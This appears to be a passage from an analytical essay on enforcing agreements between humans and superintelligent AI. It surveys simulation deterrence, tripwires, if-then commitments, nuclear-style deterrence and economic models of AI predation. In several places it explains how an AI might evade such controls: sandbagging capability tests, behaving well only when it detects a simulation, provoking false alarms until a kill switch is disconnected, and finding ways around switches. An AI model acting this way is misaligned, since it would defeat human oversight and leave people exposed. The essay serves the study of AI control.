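If *x* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.63, an AI with a capability of 10 needs a weight of at least 0.76, while one with a capability of 100 needs at least 0.97. The exact figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The required weight rises because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal by leaving resources to people, so it has to care about them more. An enforcer more capable than the AI it was restraining would therefore need a higher minimum weight than that AI.

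This assumes that the enforcer, like the AI, can always put more resources to use. If people could build an enforcer whose goal took few resources to satisfy completely, it would gain little from taking anyone else's, and in Mohseni's model the alignment it needed would no longer approach perfection. Such a goal might suit the job, since the enforcer would only have to detect and answer breaches of one agreement. Both parties could also inspect its design before switching it on. But even this narrow job may require general intelligence if the enforcer has to anticipate a superintelligent opponent. Its designers would then have to make sure that it had the modest goal they intended, which is much the same problem that they had failed to solve for the AI.

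Where the guardians come from also matters. Mohseni models a population of AI systems in which misaligned variants grow faster because they keep the resources that aligned ones leave to people. Suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of their resources, and monitors detect a misaligned variant half the time and then remove 80% of what it has. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 80% = 40%, more than the 20% it gains, so misaligned variants die out.

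If the monitors come from the same population as the variants they watch, misaligned variants take over once they make up more than half of it, because misaligned monitors catch nobody and the expected penalty falls below 0.2. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside that population. Human monitors would qualify but might not understand what a superintelligent AI was doing, while an AI monitor might understand it but share the faults of the AI it watches.

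Human governments often escape the regress, so it doesn't show that enforcement is impossible. It is a much stronger objection to an enforcer that outranks everyone, because people could rely only on its goals. An enforcer that others could still defeat or cut off from resources can be part of a loop like Hurwicz's, but it could not win every conflict.

### The cosmic host

A few candidates might already stand above both people and AI, so nobody would need to build them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilisations spread across galaxies, superintelligent AIs built elsewhere, a god, or the operators of a simulation in which humanity lives. In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that such a host probably exists, because it could exist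 in several separate ways. The universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, and some physical theories imply other universes. The simulation argument also makes it a serious possibility that beings like us live in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation.

The host might influence places it cannot reach. Suppose an AI on Earth cares about what happens in a distant region that the host controls. The host could predict how the AI would behave and treat that region better or worse accordingly. An AI that understood this would have a reason to follow the host's norms, even with no prospect of contact. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to be better than people at working out what those norms are and why it should follow them. A civilisation out of the host's reach today might also come into contact with it later.

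The best case for the host as an enforcer depends on the host wanting what people want. Bostrom writes mainly about what people may owe the host, and warns them against insisting that human norms prevail no matter what. He thinks the host would probably favour AI that cooperates and has a limited appetite for resources, which could be good for people. But he also considers that alignment failures everywhere might produce AIs with the same goal. If such AIs made up most of the host, it might prefer that people fail at alignment too.

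The host might also choose not to act. Bostrom compares the host to parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that would guarantee that choice, but who might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. Simulators might have to stay out of their simulation for it to serve its purpose. A host with many members might also be too divided to enforce anything.

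In the earlier deterrence condition, the harm *H* that a host could do might be enormous, but *q*, the chance that it would act, is unknown. An AI also couldn't be sure whether the host would punish it for breaking the agreement or for keeping it. States have broken treaties throughout history without any punishment that observers could trace to a cosmic host. This gives an AI little reason to expect a host to enforce this particular agreement, though it doesn't show that no host exists.

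### Could a possible simulation deter an AI?

Rolf Nelson proposed that people could create a threat of this kind themselves. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and earlier posts on the same blog, he wanted to restrain a rogue AI that people had no power over by using the possibility that it was in a simulation. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the broader idea anthropic capture, in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave as the simulators would want.

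Before anyone built a superintelligent AI, people would publicly promise that if they later built a friendly one, they would have it simulate the rogue AIs they might have built by mistake. Each simulated AI would receive the same observations as a real one. The simulators would let it achieve its goal if it spared people, but would switch it off first if it turned on them. A real rogue AI that knew about the promise could not tell whether it was real or simulated, so it might spare people to be safe.

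Let *s* be the chance, in the AI's estimation, that it is in such a simulation, and *v* the fraction of its goal that it could achieve while sparing people. If it attacks, it gets everything in the real world and nothing in a simulation, so it can expect 1 − *s*. It does better by sparing people if

*s* > 1 − *v*.

In one of Nelson's examples, an AI that spares people still gets 99.9% of what it could otherwise get. A suspicion of slightly more than one in a thousand would then be enough to restrain it.

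The threat is much weaker if people want more than that. In the four-period example, the AI would keep the agreement only if it thought there was at least a 57% chance that it was in a simulation. Nelson's method might save people's lives or a small reserve of land, but it could hardly enforce an equal division of the world's resources.

It does avoid two weaknesses of ordinary guarantors, since an AI inside a simulation cannot hide a breach from whoever runs it and may be unable to disable them. Nelson also found support in the philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*. Elga imagined a villain who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will make the duplicate suffer unless it surrenders. Because the villain can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate, Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that the villain ought to surrender.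 Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in practice. He also admitted that he and his readers would dismiss such a threat to themselves as idiotic, but thought an AI might reason differently.

Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, listed several ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered whether the world was real. Its designers might have given it a fixed belief that it was not in a simulation, or a goal that only things outside any simulation could satisfy. An AI built to make as many real paperclips as possible would lose nothing if its simulated paperclips disappeared, so it would act as though its world were real. The threat works better on an AI with a finite goal that it can reach inside a simulation, such as completing a calculation.

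Even an AI that took the possibility seriously might not know what its simulators wanted. Michael Vassar commented on Nelson's post that the AI might think it more likely to be in another type of simulation, where friendly behaviour was not the best policy. *Message to Any Future AI*, which develops Nelson's proposal, addresses AIs directly and argues that they are probably in a simulation that tests their benevolence to humans. An AI would still have to decide whether to believe people with an obvious interest in persuading it.

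The AI might also find a way to tell a simulation from the real world, perhaps by running enormous calculations to see whether its world had the computing power of a real one. Some car makers installed engine software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Similarly, an AI that could recognise a simulation could behave well there and attack people in the real world.

Nelson's plan has its own commitment problem. Once a friendly AI existed, the people who made the promise would be safe, and simulating rogue AIs would use resources without making them safer. Vassar doubted that people could bind themselves to run the simulations. Nelson had tried to make such promises easier to keep by limiting them to about a hundred-thousandth of people's future resources. A smaller promise is easier to believe, but nobody would be able to enforce it.

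Nelson called his method a possible last line of defence. He thought it would probably fail but might be worth trying, given the stakes. That seems reasonable for an AI with a modest, finite goal, which could spare people while giving up little. An AI whose goal required unlimited real resources would be much harder to deter this way, and people would need protection from it more.

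## Can a small force work as a tripwire?

A tripwire is a small force or device that triggers a larger response if violated. It suits a guarantor that could not win a fight itself, because someone else carries out the larger response.

In the military version, a strong state (the backer) stations a few soldiers where an attacker would have to go through them. An attack would kill them, which would make it very hard for the backer to stay out of the war. The attacker foresees this and doesn't attack. The soldiers raise the chance that the backer acts (*q* in the earlier deterrence condition, *p* × *q* × *H* > *G*), but they hardly affect who would win.

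The classic example is West Berlin, which was Western-held territory inside communist East Germany during the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the strategist Thomas Schelling asked what its garrison of about 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 with their allies, could do against the entire Red Army. He answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would involve the pride and reputation of the American government so deeply that the fighting could not stop there. West Berlin was also too small for the Americans to overlook a minor encroachment, so the Soviets could not hope to take it a street at a time. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) quotes Schelling's passage on the garrison before arguing against it.

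A treaty commits a backer less firmly than stationed troops do. The United States wrote loopholes into its alliances after 1945, such as clauses letting each member decide what help was appropriate. France found a way out of its promise to defend Czechoslovakia in 1938. Schelling argued that a government would find it much harder to explain away its own dead soldiers.

### The Commonwealth force in Zimbabwe

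Walter's example of a tripwire is the force that Britain organised for Zimbabwe, then called Rhodesia, at the end of its civil war in 1979. The Patriotic Front, which was fighting the white-minority government, had to gather its guerrillas at known assembly points, where they would be easy to attack. According to Walter, it signed the peace agreement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops to stay until a new government was in place. Some of them lived at the assembly points with the guerrillas. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe later called this "really vital", because it stopped the Rhodesian forces and their South African supporters from attacking. In earlier talks, he had said he would rather control the army and give the white leader, Ian Smith, every seat in parliament than have a parliamentary majority while Smith kept the army.

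The terms also helped keep both sides to the agreement. The assembly points were near the guerrillas' areas of operation and far from Rhodesian bases, and many were close enough to Mozambique or Zambia for the guerrillas to escape across the border. Black Zimbabweans, who made up 97% of the population, gained an equal vote. White Rhodesians kept a fifth of the seats in the lower house and control of the air force. They also kept the right to British citizenship, which gave them an escape route too. They believed that Britain favoured them, which Walter thinks made them feel safer.

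As in Sudan, such terms left the guarantor with less to deter. Zimbabwe is good evidence that a small force can persuade a frightened party to sign, but weaker evidence that 1,200 soldiers could have held back an army determined to attack.

### The case against tripwires

Reiter and Poast think that small deployments rarely deter anyone. On Berlin, they cite archives that opened after Schelling wrote. Soviet and East German leaders discussed how to stop people leaving for the West, how to win recognition for East Germany and whether to close off access to West Berlin. They did not discuss invading West Berlin, even as a contingency, and in 1961 they chose to close the border. The garrison may therefore have been guarding against an attack that nobody planned, which badly weakens the most famous example of a tripwire but doesn't refute it. Leaders who took an American response for granted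 might never have bothered to discuss an invasion, and nobody knows what they would have discussed if the garrison had left.

Korea is better evidence, because the size of the American force there changed. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans put the number of Americans at between 500 and 2,400, and American officials recognised that they were leaving only a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950. He allowed that the United States might intervene and wanted to win before it could, telling Kim that Southerners and Americans "should not have time to come to their senses."

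Strategists call a conquest a fait accompli when it happens so fast that the backer must either accept it or take heavy losses to reverse it. Suppose a conquest is worth 12 to an attacker, everyone would see it happen, and the backer has an even chance of responding. If reinforcements can arrive in time to do harm worth 30, the expected harm is 15, which is enough to deter the attack. If the attacker can dig in first and reduce the harm to 10, even a certain response won't deter it. The deaths of soldiers in a tripwire force might make the backer more willing to fight, but they don't help its reinforcements arrive sooner.

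Reiter and Poast don't claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. Stalin also hoped that a war would help Moscow keep control of the communist world and prevent China from becoming a rival for its leadership. Another explanation is that a January 1950 speech by Secretary of State Dean Acheson made him doubt American resolve, because it seemed to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen". Their remaining case, Belgium in 1914, is a counterfactual. They argue that a large British force stationed there before the war would have deterred Germany, but that a tripwire probably would not have. The German planner Alfred von Schlieffen did write that the English army's presence would make the march through Belgium very difficult, but that is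 little help in judging what a token force would have done.

Slack (2018) is more optimistic in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*. He argues that a small force can deter an invasion if nationalism in the backer's country is strong enough to force its government to respond, and if the backer can send enough troops afterwards to deny the attacker the territory or trap it in a long war. His example of failure is Cyprus, where the backer could not send those troops. Korea in 1950 is a difficult case for this theory, because the United States could send an army, and did, but the invasion was not deterred. The theory can accommodate Korea if it also requires that the backer be able to respond in time.

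Slack also expects a determined attacker to look for moves too small or indirect to trigger the tripwire. He disagrees with Reiter and Poast about how much a few soldiers add, but all three think those soldiers are of little use without a strong enough force behind them.

### Do soldiers' deaths make people want war?

Schelling's argument assumes that an attack on a country's soldiers makes it hard for their government to do nothing, but there are well-known counterexamples. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States also withdrew its forces from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing peacekeepers there in 1983 and 1993. A defender of Schelling could answer that his theory concerns attacks by another state's army, and that no such army carried out the attacks in Beirut and Mogadishu. The attacks on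 the destroyers are harder to explain.

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the effect on public opinion in an experiment they described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They gave 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

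| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of American troops in the country | No troops | About +3 |
| A few thousand American troops in the country | No troops | About +3 |
| Alliance with the United States | No alliance | About +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
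| Several thousand American casualties | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties | Several hundred | About −17 |

The presence of American troops therefore mattered much less than the likely result and cost of the war. But the attacker in these scenarios had not yet struck the Americans, so the experiment did not test the effect of their deaths. Musgrave and Ward tested attacks on American troops overseas in two more experiments for *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the rise seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern for America's reputation.

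A more recent survey suggests that many people may not know that a tripwire exists. 38 North's *Public Perceptions About What the US Would Do if North Korea Invaded* (2025) found that 37% of American respondents thought the United States should commit troops and air support if North Korea invaded the South. The survey did not mention the more than 28,500 American personnel already there. Respondents would hear about them in news of an attack, but if Musgrave and Ward are right, that might not change many minds.

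Deaths can also turn people against a war that has already begun. *Losing on the Home Front?* used surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan, and compared their answers by when they happened to be interviewed. Battlefield casualties increased news coverage and the demand for withdrawal. A tripwire has to start a response rather than sustain one, but an attacker might reasonably expect the backer's enthusiasm to fade.

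Public opinion is not the same as *q*. A president can go to war without a large rise in support, and an attacker may be unwilling to risk that. Reiter and Poast also cite research by Rachel Stein, who found that leaders can stir up a public's desire for revenge or leave it dormant. A tripwire probably makes inaction harder for a government, but it doesn't make action automatic in the way Schelling's account of Berlin implied.

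### Who would back a tripwire against superintelligent AI?

Suppose an agreement leaves human crews in charge of certain power stations and chip factories, and an AI attacks one of these sites. People everywhere would have a strong reason to respond, probably a stronger one than Americans had to fight for Berlin. But the tripwire's effectiveness would depend on the armies, police forces and engineers that responded. If the AI could defeat all of them, the attack would draw people into a war they would lose, and the AI would know that in advance.

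A human backer is therefore most useful while AI systems still need those power stations or people can still shut down much of their hardware. After that, the tripwire would need another backer, such as another AI, which people would also have to trust.

It is also hard to know where to put the tripwire. The Soviets could not take West Berlin without meeting the garrison, but an AI could break an agreement without going near a human crew, for instance by copying itself to computers elsewhere. This is Slack's problem of attacks that avoid the tripwire, and an AI would have more ways to avoid it than an army would.

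An automatic response could solve part of the problem. For example, a switch might cut the power to a data centre if the guards stopped sending a signal. Nobody would need nerve or the public's permission to use it, and it might be the only response fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times faster and the Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

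But automation can only raise *q*, not the harm the response does. It also creates a risk of false alarms. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each day has about a 31% chance of at least one in a year. If people can cancel the response, the AI can try to persuade them to do it. If they can't, the response goes ahead even when the alarm is false. An AI might also cause false alarms on purpose until people disconnected the system.

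### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a tripwire triggered by an AI's capability, so the response can come before the AI has done anything wrong. A developer or government announces in advance that it will take a certain step, such as pausing development until it has better safeguards, if tests show that an AI has a certain ability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack unaided.

A tripwire is attractive mainly because an AI would reach a low enough line while people could still stop it, so no one would have to defeat a superintelligence. A pause could also prevent the power shift that makes an enforcer necessary.

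However, nobody dies when an AI passes a threshold on a test, so there is no anger to push the developer to keep its promise. Meanwhile, the fear of falling behind competitors gives it a reason to reinterpret the result or change the threshold.

Glenn Snyder, another Cold War strategist, pointed out in 1961 that nobody needed a tripwire to learn that Soviet forces had crossed the border. The Berlin garrison's purpose was to involve the United States. In an if-then commitment, the test also has to show when the AI has crossed the threshold, and the AI taking the test can affect the result.

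### Why a capable AI might hide its ability

Mohseni models sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In the model, an AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned or misaligned, and the two traits are independent. A highly capable AI can show its ability or hide it, and hiding it lowers its payoff by *ζ*. Evaluators detect the hiding with probability *η*. People then either halt the AI, which is worth 0 to everyone, or let it continue, which is worth *V* to the AI.

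If people halt every AI that they know to be highly capable, an honest one gets 0, while one that hides can expect (1 − *η*)*V* − *ζ*. Hiding therefore pays whenever

*ζ* < (1 − *η*)*V*.

This condition doesn't depend on whether the AI is aligned. An aligned AI also loses the chance to continue if it is honest, and it may have an extra reason to hide because it values the good it expects to do for people.

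The result also assumes that highly capable AIs are risky enough, on average, that people would rather halt one than let it continue, and rare enough that people are willing to continue with an AI that appears weak. Mohseni proves that under these conditions, every highly capable AI hides its ability in every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random. If highly capable AIs are too common, there is no such equilibrium, because people would no longer trust an appearance of weakness.

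For example, suppose 20 out of 100 AIs are highly capable, continuing is worth 10 to an AI, the effort of hiding subtracts 1, and evaluators detect 60% of attempts to hide. Hiding then has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so all 20 try it and eight succeed. Those eight are mixed in with the 80 AIs that really are weak, so the chance that an AI that doesn't trigger the tripwire is highly capable falls from 20% to about 9%. If evaluators detect only 10% of attempts, the chance falls only to about 18%, and people learn almost nothing. Hiding stops being worthwhile only if evaluators detect at least 90% of attempts.

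Aligned and misaligned AIs sandbag equally often in this model, so detecting an attempt to sandbag would not reveal whether the AI was misaligned.

The model requires an AI that understands the rule and wants to continue. Mohseni notes that researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, which shows that they can, but not that they would choose to. A more important limitation is that the model has only two levels of capability. Real developers can test an AI repeatedly as it improves, and might catch it crossing a low line before it is good enough to fool them. Repeated testing would fail if the AI learned to hide its abilities before it reached the line, or if it improved too much between tests.

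Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. People could also reward honesty. In the example with 60% detection, an AI would do better to show its ability if honesty earned it something worth more than 3, such as a promise to restart it later on agreed terms. But this solution has its own commitment problem, because an AI that had already been honest and accepted a halt could not make people keep that promise.

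It may be easier to tie the tripwire to something other than test results, because an AI can answer test questions wrong on purpose but would have more trouble hiding a factory with no people in it. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power. A government could, for instance, promise to halt further automation when robots were about to replace the last human workers in the chip supply chain.

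## Can a weaker party make breaking the agreement cost too much?

A country that would lose a war may still be able to hurt the winner so badly that winning isn't worth it. France built its nuclear forces on this idea. According to Fried, in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, General Pierre Gallois developed the theory of *dissuasion du faible au fort*, or deterrence of the strong by the weak, which justified a small, independent French arsenal. Hyland (1985) states in *French Nuclear Forces* that a weak state can deter a strong one if the damage it can do outweighs the value of conquering it.

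President Charles de Gaulle said in 1963 that "deterrence is proportional to the stake". Under the deterrence condition given earlier, France had to make the harm *H* large compared with the Soviet gain *G*, however much damage the Soviet Union could do in return. France still doesn't base the size of its arsenal on other countries' forces, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*.

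Nuclear weapons suit a weak state because even a few can do so much damage. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that one French submarine carries as much firepower as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War. He added that no state, however powerful, could shield itself from the French arsenal, according to *“Forward Deterrence” and the New Age of France's Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Japanese research institute JIIA.

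The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that almost any nuclear state could do the same. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, discussed China, which had perhaps 160 missiles of doubtful accuracy and 80 obsolete bombers to deter the Soviet Union. A 1979 study had questioned whether this was enough, since the Soviets had almost certainly located virtually every Chinese missile and aircraft. Waltz replied that locating "virtually" all of them was not good enough for the Soviets. A major attack on their ten largest cities would have destroyed a quarter of their industrial capacity, and nothing they could gain in China was worth even a small risk of that.

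An old objection to such threats is that retaliating after an attack saves nobody and may bring a second, worse attack, so a ruthless enemy might bet that the victim won't retaliate. Waltz answered that the enemy would be betting its own cities, and would hold back if it thought retaliation merely possible. French doctrine, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes it, goes further and requires that an attacker be certain it cannot escape a nuclear reply, however intense its surprise attack.

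Waltz also thought that defenders usually care more about keeping their territory than attackers do about taking it, which makes the defenders' threats easier to believe. This advantage disappears when the territory is in dispute, so he advised small nuclear states to keep their claims modest. People bargaining with an AI could follow the same advice. A threat of mutual ruin is believable if it protects their homes and food supply, but much less so if it protects their share of the AI's asteroid-mining income.

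### What the stronger side must be unable to find or disable

Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force. Some of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm. And it must be impossible to set off by accident or without authority.

He thought that small forces could easily meet the first requirement, because a disarming strike takes so much knowledge. The attacker has to be sure how many warheads there are, where each one is, and that none will move or fire before the strike arrives. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest.

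The weaker side's ability to retaliate depends heavily on each weapon's chance of surviving a surprise attack. Suppose it has 20 weapons and an attack has a 0.9 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the attacker improves its chance to 0.99 per weapon, this falls to 18%. At 0.999 it falls to 2%, and the weaker side would need about 2,100 weapons to get back to 88%. If the attacker found a fault shared by all the weapons, such as one that let it block the order to fire, no number of them would be enough.

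The damage a warhead does when it explodes over a city depends on physics, which a cleverer opponent can't change. But the opponent could interfere with everything that has to happen before the explosion. The weapon has to stay hidden or protected, the order has to reach it, and the missile has to get past the defences. France relies mainly on submarines, which Fried calls undetectable, and has kept at least one on patrol at all times since the 1970s.

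Even between states, hiding weapons may be getting harder. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientist Keir Lieber argues that more accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing have undercut the two main ways of protecting an arsenal, hardening it and concealing it. The MIT scientists Carr and MacDonald, responding to a related article, accepted that many of these technologies are improving but wanted much stronger evidence that a new era had begun. Weapons that survive an attack must also get past enemy defences. In 2026 Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992, and *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, links the size of the arsenal to the need to saturate those defences. France therefore has to take account of its rivals' defences, even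 though it can ignore how many weapons they have.

A superintelligent AI would presumably be better than any state at finding submarines, breaking into command systems and intercepting missiles. If so, the French method would work against it only while those tasks stayed difficult even for a superintelligence. People would also have trouble choosing targets, because an AI might have no cities and might rely on the same power stations and chip factories that people needed.

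### Thompson's four situations

A strong party may also hold back because robbing the weak is unprofitable. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) applies this idea to AI. He assumes an AI that gives no weight to people's welfare and wants something they produce. His example is an AI that makes paperclips and needs zinc. He then removes people's protections one at a time.

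**People can punish the AI.** The AI gets *E* from buying zinc at the market price, *S* from stealing it, and −*P* if people punish the theft and take the zinc back. Since *S* > *E* > −*P*, the AI would rather steal than buy, but would rather buy than be punished. The punishment might be a fine, a limit on its electricity or computing power, or the loss of a bond it had posted. People will punish the theft only if they would lose less by doing so than by accepting it. If they would lose 8 by accepting the theft and 5 by punishing it, the threat is believable and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, the AI steals. Nuclear retaliation doesn't meet this condition because it recovers nothing and may make matters worse, which is why Waltz had to rely on the attacker's uncertainty.

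**People can flee.** Now the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. If it steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking only enough that people stay. It gets *S* in the period when it steals and a smaller amount *R* in each later period, or a steady *T* if it skims, where *S* > *T* > *R* > *E*. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the value it puts today on one unit of gain in the next period. It skims if

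*δ*(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If stealing brings 10 in the first period and 2 in each later period, while skimming brings 6 in every period, an AI with a *δ* of at least 0.5 will skim.

**People are trapped**, perhaps because there are no rivals or because the rivals collude. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the country's output because he can tax it for years. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to produce much afterwards, so its takings fall from *S* to *R*. The condition for restraint is the same as before, with taxes in place of skimming. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to meet it easily, since software that can be backed up has no natural lifespan and has good reason to be patient. He warns that some safety proposals could therefore backfire by making AI systems care only about the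 short term.

**The AI has only one chance to steal.** This may be because it has many rivals and no secure claim on anyone's future output. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can then ignore them, which is worth *I*, or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. Waiting reduces the value of that zinc from *E* to *βE*, where *β* is again a number between 0 and 1, so the AI pays if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. If the zinc is worth 6 and ignoring people is worth 3, it pays when *β* is at least 0.5. Thompson adapted this model from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

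| Situation | If the threat is credible or the AI is patient | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish | The AI buys, which is the best result for people | The AI steals |
| People can flee | The AI skims a little each period | The AI steals, then some people move to a rival that skims |
| People are trapped | The AI taxes them each period | The AI takes everything, in every period |
| The AI has one chance to take | The AI pays in advance, which is again the best result for people | The AI ignores people, who live at subsistence |

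Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't credibly threaten punishment, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He also writes that people's welfare gets worse with each step. His payoffs don't support this, because even when people can neither punish the AI nor leave, a patient AI gives them as much as they got when they could punish it.

These results are less comforting for anyone who wants to enforce an agreement. Skimming and taxation are both kinds of theft, and in the two middle situations the AI never pays for what it takes. Its patience limits how much people lose but doesn't make it keep any agreement with them. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where a patient AI would feed, educate and treat its slaves if that raised their output. That would be better than extinction, but people would be unlikely to agree to it.

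Payment in advance comes closest to an enforced bargain, but an AI strong enough to take everything could collect the zinc and then take back its payment. People would be safer if they accepted payment only in things they use up quickly, such as food, medicine and electricity. They would also have to withhold production together. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal, however much the AI depends on the product.

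### How large must the threatened cost be?

Mohseni uses a higher standard than survival. He asks when people would stay at least as well off as they were before AI, if the AI doesn't care about them. The answer depends on three fractions. The first, *x*, is again the share of resources that would make people as well off as before. The second, *θ*, is the AI's independence, or the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. The third, *γ*, is the cost that people could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. The AI will agree to leave people above their old standard only if

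*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

The right side is the sum of what the AI would lose without people's help and what it would lose from their resistance. Once the AI needs no help from people, *θ* is 1 and the condition becomes *x* < *γ*.

Suppose people need a fifth of all resources and can inflict a loss of 10 on a fully independent AI. If the AI could produce 20 by controlling everything, leaving people a fifth would reduce its output by 4. That is less than 10, so it would rather leave them their share than fight. If it could produce 1,000, leaving them a fifth would reduce its output by 200, so it would do better to accept the loss of 10 and take everything. The threat stops working once the AI's possible output passes 50, even though people can still inflict the same loss.

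| AI's possible output | Part of it that depends on people | Cost of 10 as a fraction of output | Largest share the AI would leave | Enough for people who need 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | Yes |

The last row also assumes that people can do their part of the work with a share no larger than 0.31. A "yes" means only that the AI would accept such a deal if the alternative were no deal. An AI with most of the bargaining power could still hold out for a deal that left people worse off than before.

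In Mohseni's model, a more capable AI has more to gain from taking what people hold, because it can get more of what it wants out of every field and power station. France never had quite this problem with the Soviet Union, since better Soviet factories would presumably not have made conquering France fifty times more valuable.

The share that people need can shrink, though. In the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, if AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, they need only a fifth as much to live as well as before. To be safe from the AI that could produce 1,000, they would need resources to become more than a hundred times as productive. A fixed threat could keep working if this productivity rose as fast as the AI's output. Mohseni doubts that it can keep up for long, since people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point.

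### Does the AI still want what people make?

The two models are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Thompson's punishment is a cost that people impose, so it belongs in *γ*. Flight, taxation and payment in advance all work because the AI wants future human output, so they belong in 1 − *θ*. The models differ in what happens to 1 − *θ*.

Thompson assumes that robbing people leaves the AI poorer later on. In the earlier example, it gets 10 at first but only 2 a period afterwards. Suppose instead that it could run the zinc mines itself once people were out of the way, and get 7 a period from them. Taxing people brings in only 6, so the AI does better by taking everything, both immediately and in every later period. Whenever *R* is at least as large as *T*, the AI has no reason to hold back, however patient it is. Patience might even make things worse, because a patient AI would be more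 willing to spend years building machines to replace people.

Thompson gives a reason to expect that AI will keep wanting human output. Even if it could mine zinc better than humans, its computing power might be worth more in other uses, such as interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. Mohseni accepts that people might always add something, but points out that they must also add more than they use. If people raise the AI's output by 5% but need 20% of the resources, an AI that doesn't care about them gains by using those resources itself.

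An encompassing interest can end when a substitute becomes available, as farmers' interest in horses and mules did once they had tractors. Mohseni adds a parallel from biology. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, a part that does essential work in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do the work it still needed.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect of its work, for instance through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, if defining and enforcing the deal didn't cost too much. This is the weakest part of his argument, because an AI that wants nothing people have is hard to bribe, and a deal that needs enforcing would still need an enforcer that both sides lack.

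His models therefore fit the years when AI systems still rely on people to build and supply them. Mohseni's condition fits a fully independent AI better, and whether that AI keeps the agreement then depends on the losses people can impose if it doesn't.

### Can the cost grow with the AI's wealth?

In the example, the damage people could do stayed at 10 however rich the AI became. That is realistic for a threat against particular buildings. But if people could always destroy 30% of what the AI owned, *γ* would stay at 0.3 and the threat would work at any level of output.

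One way to make the penalty for breaking the agreement grow with the AI is to put the AI's own assets at risk. The bond that Thompson mentions could be a fixed fraction of everything the AI owns, or every new factory could contain a switch that people control. The AI would have to keep adding to the bond or installing switches as it grew, and it would gain by stopping as soon as it thought it could get away with it. It would also have a strong incentive to look for a way around the switches, just as a nuclear attacker looks for the other side's submarines. People would have to detect either move while they could still respond.

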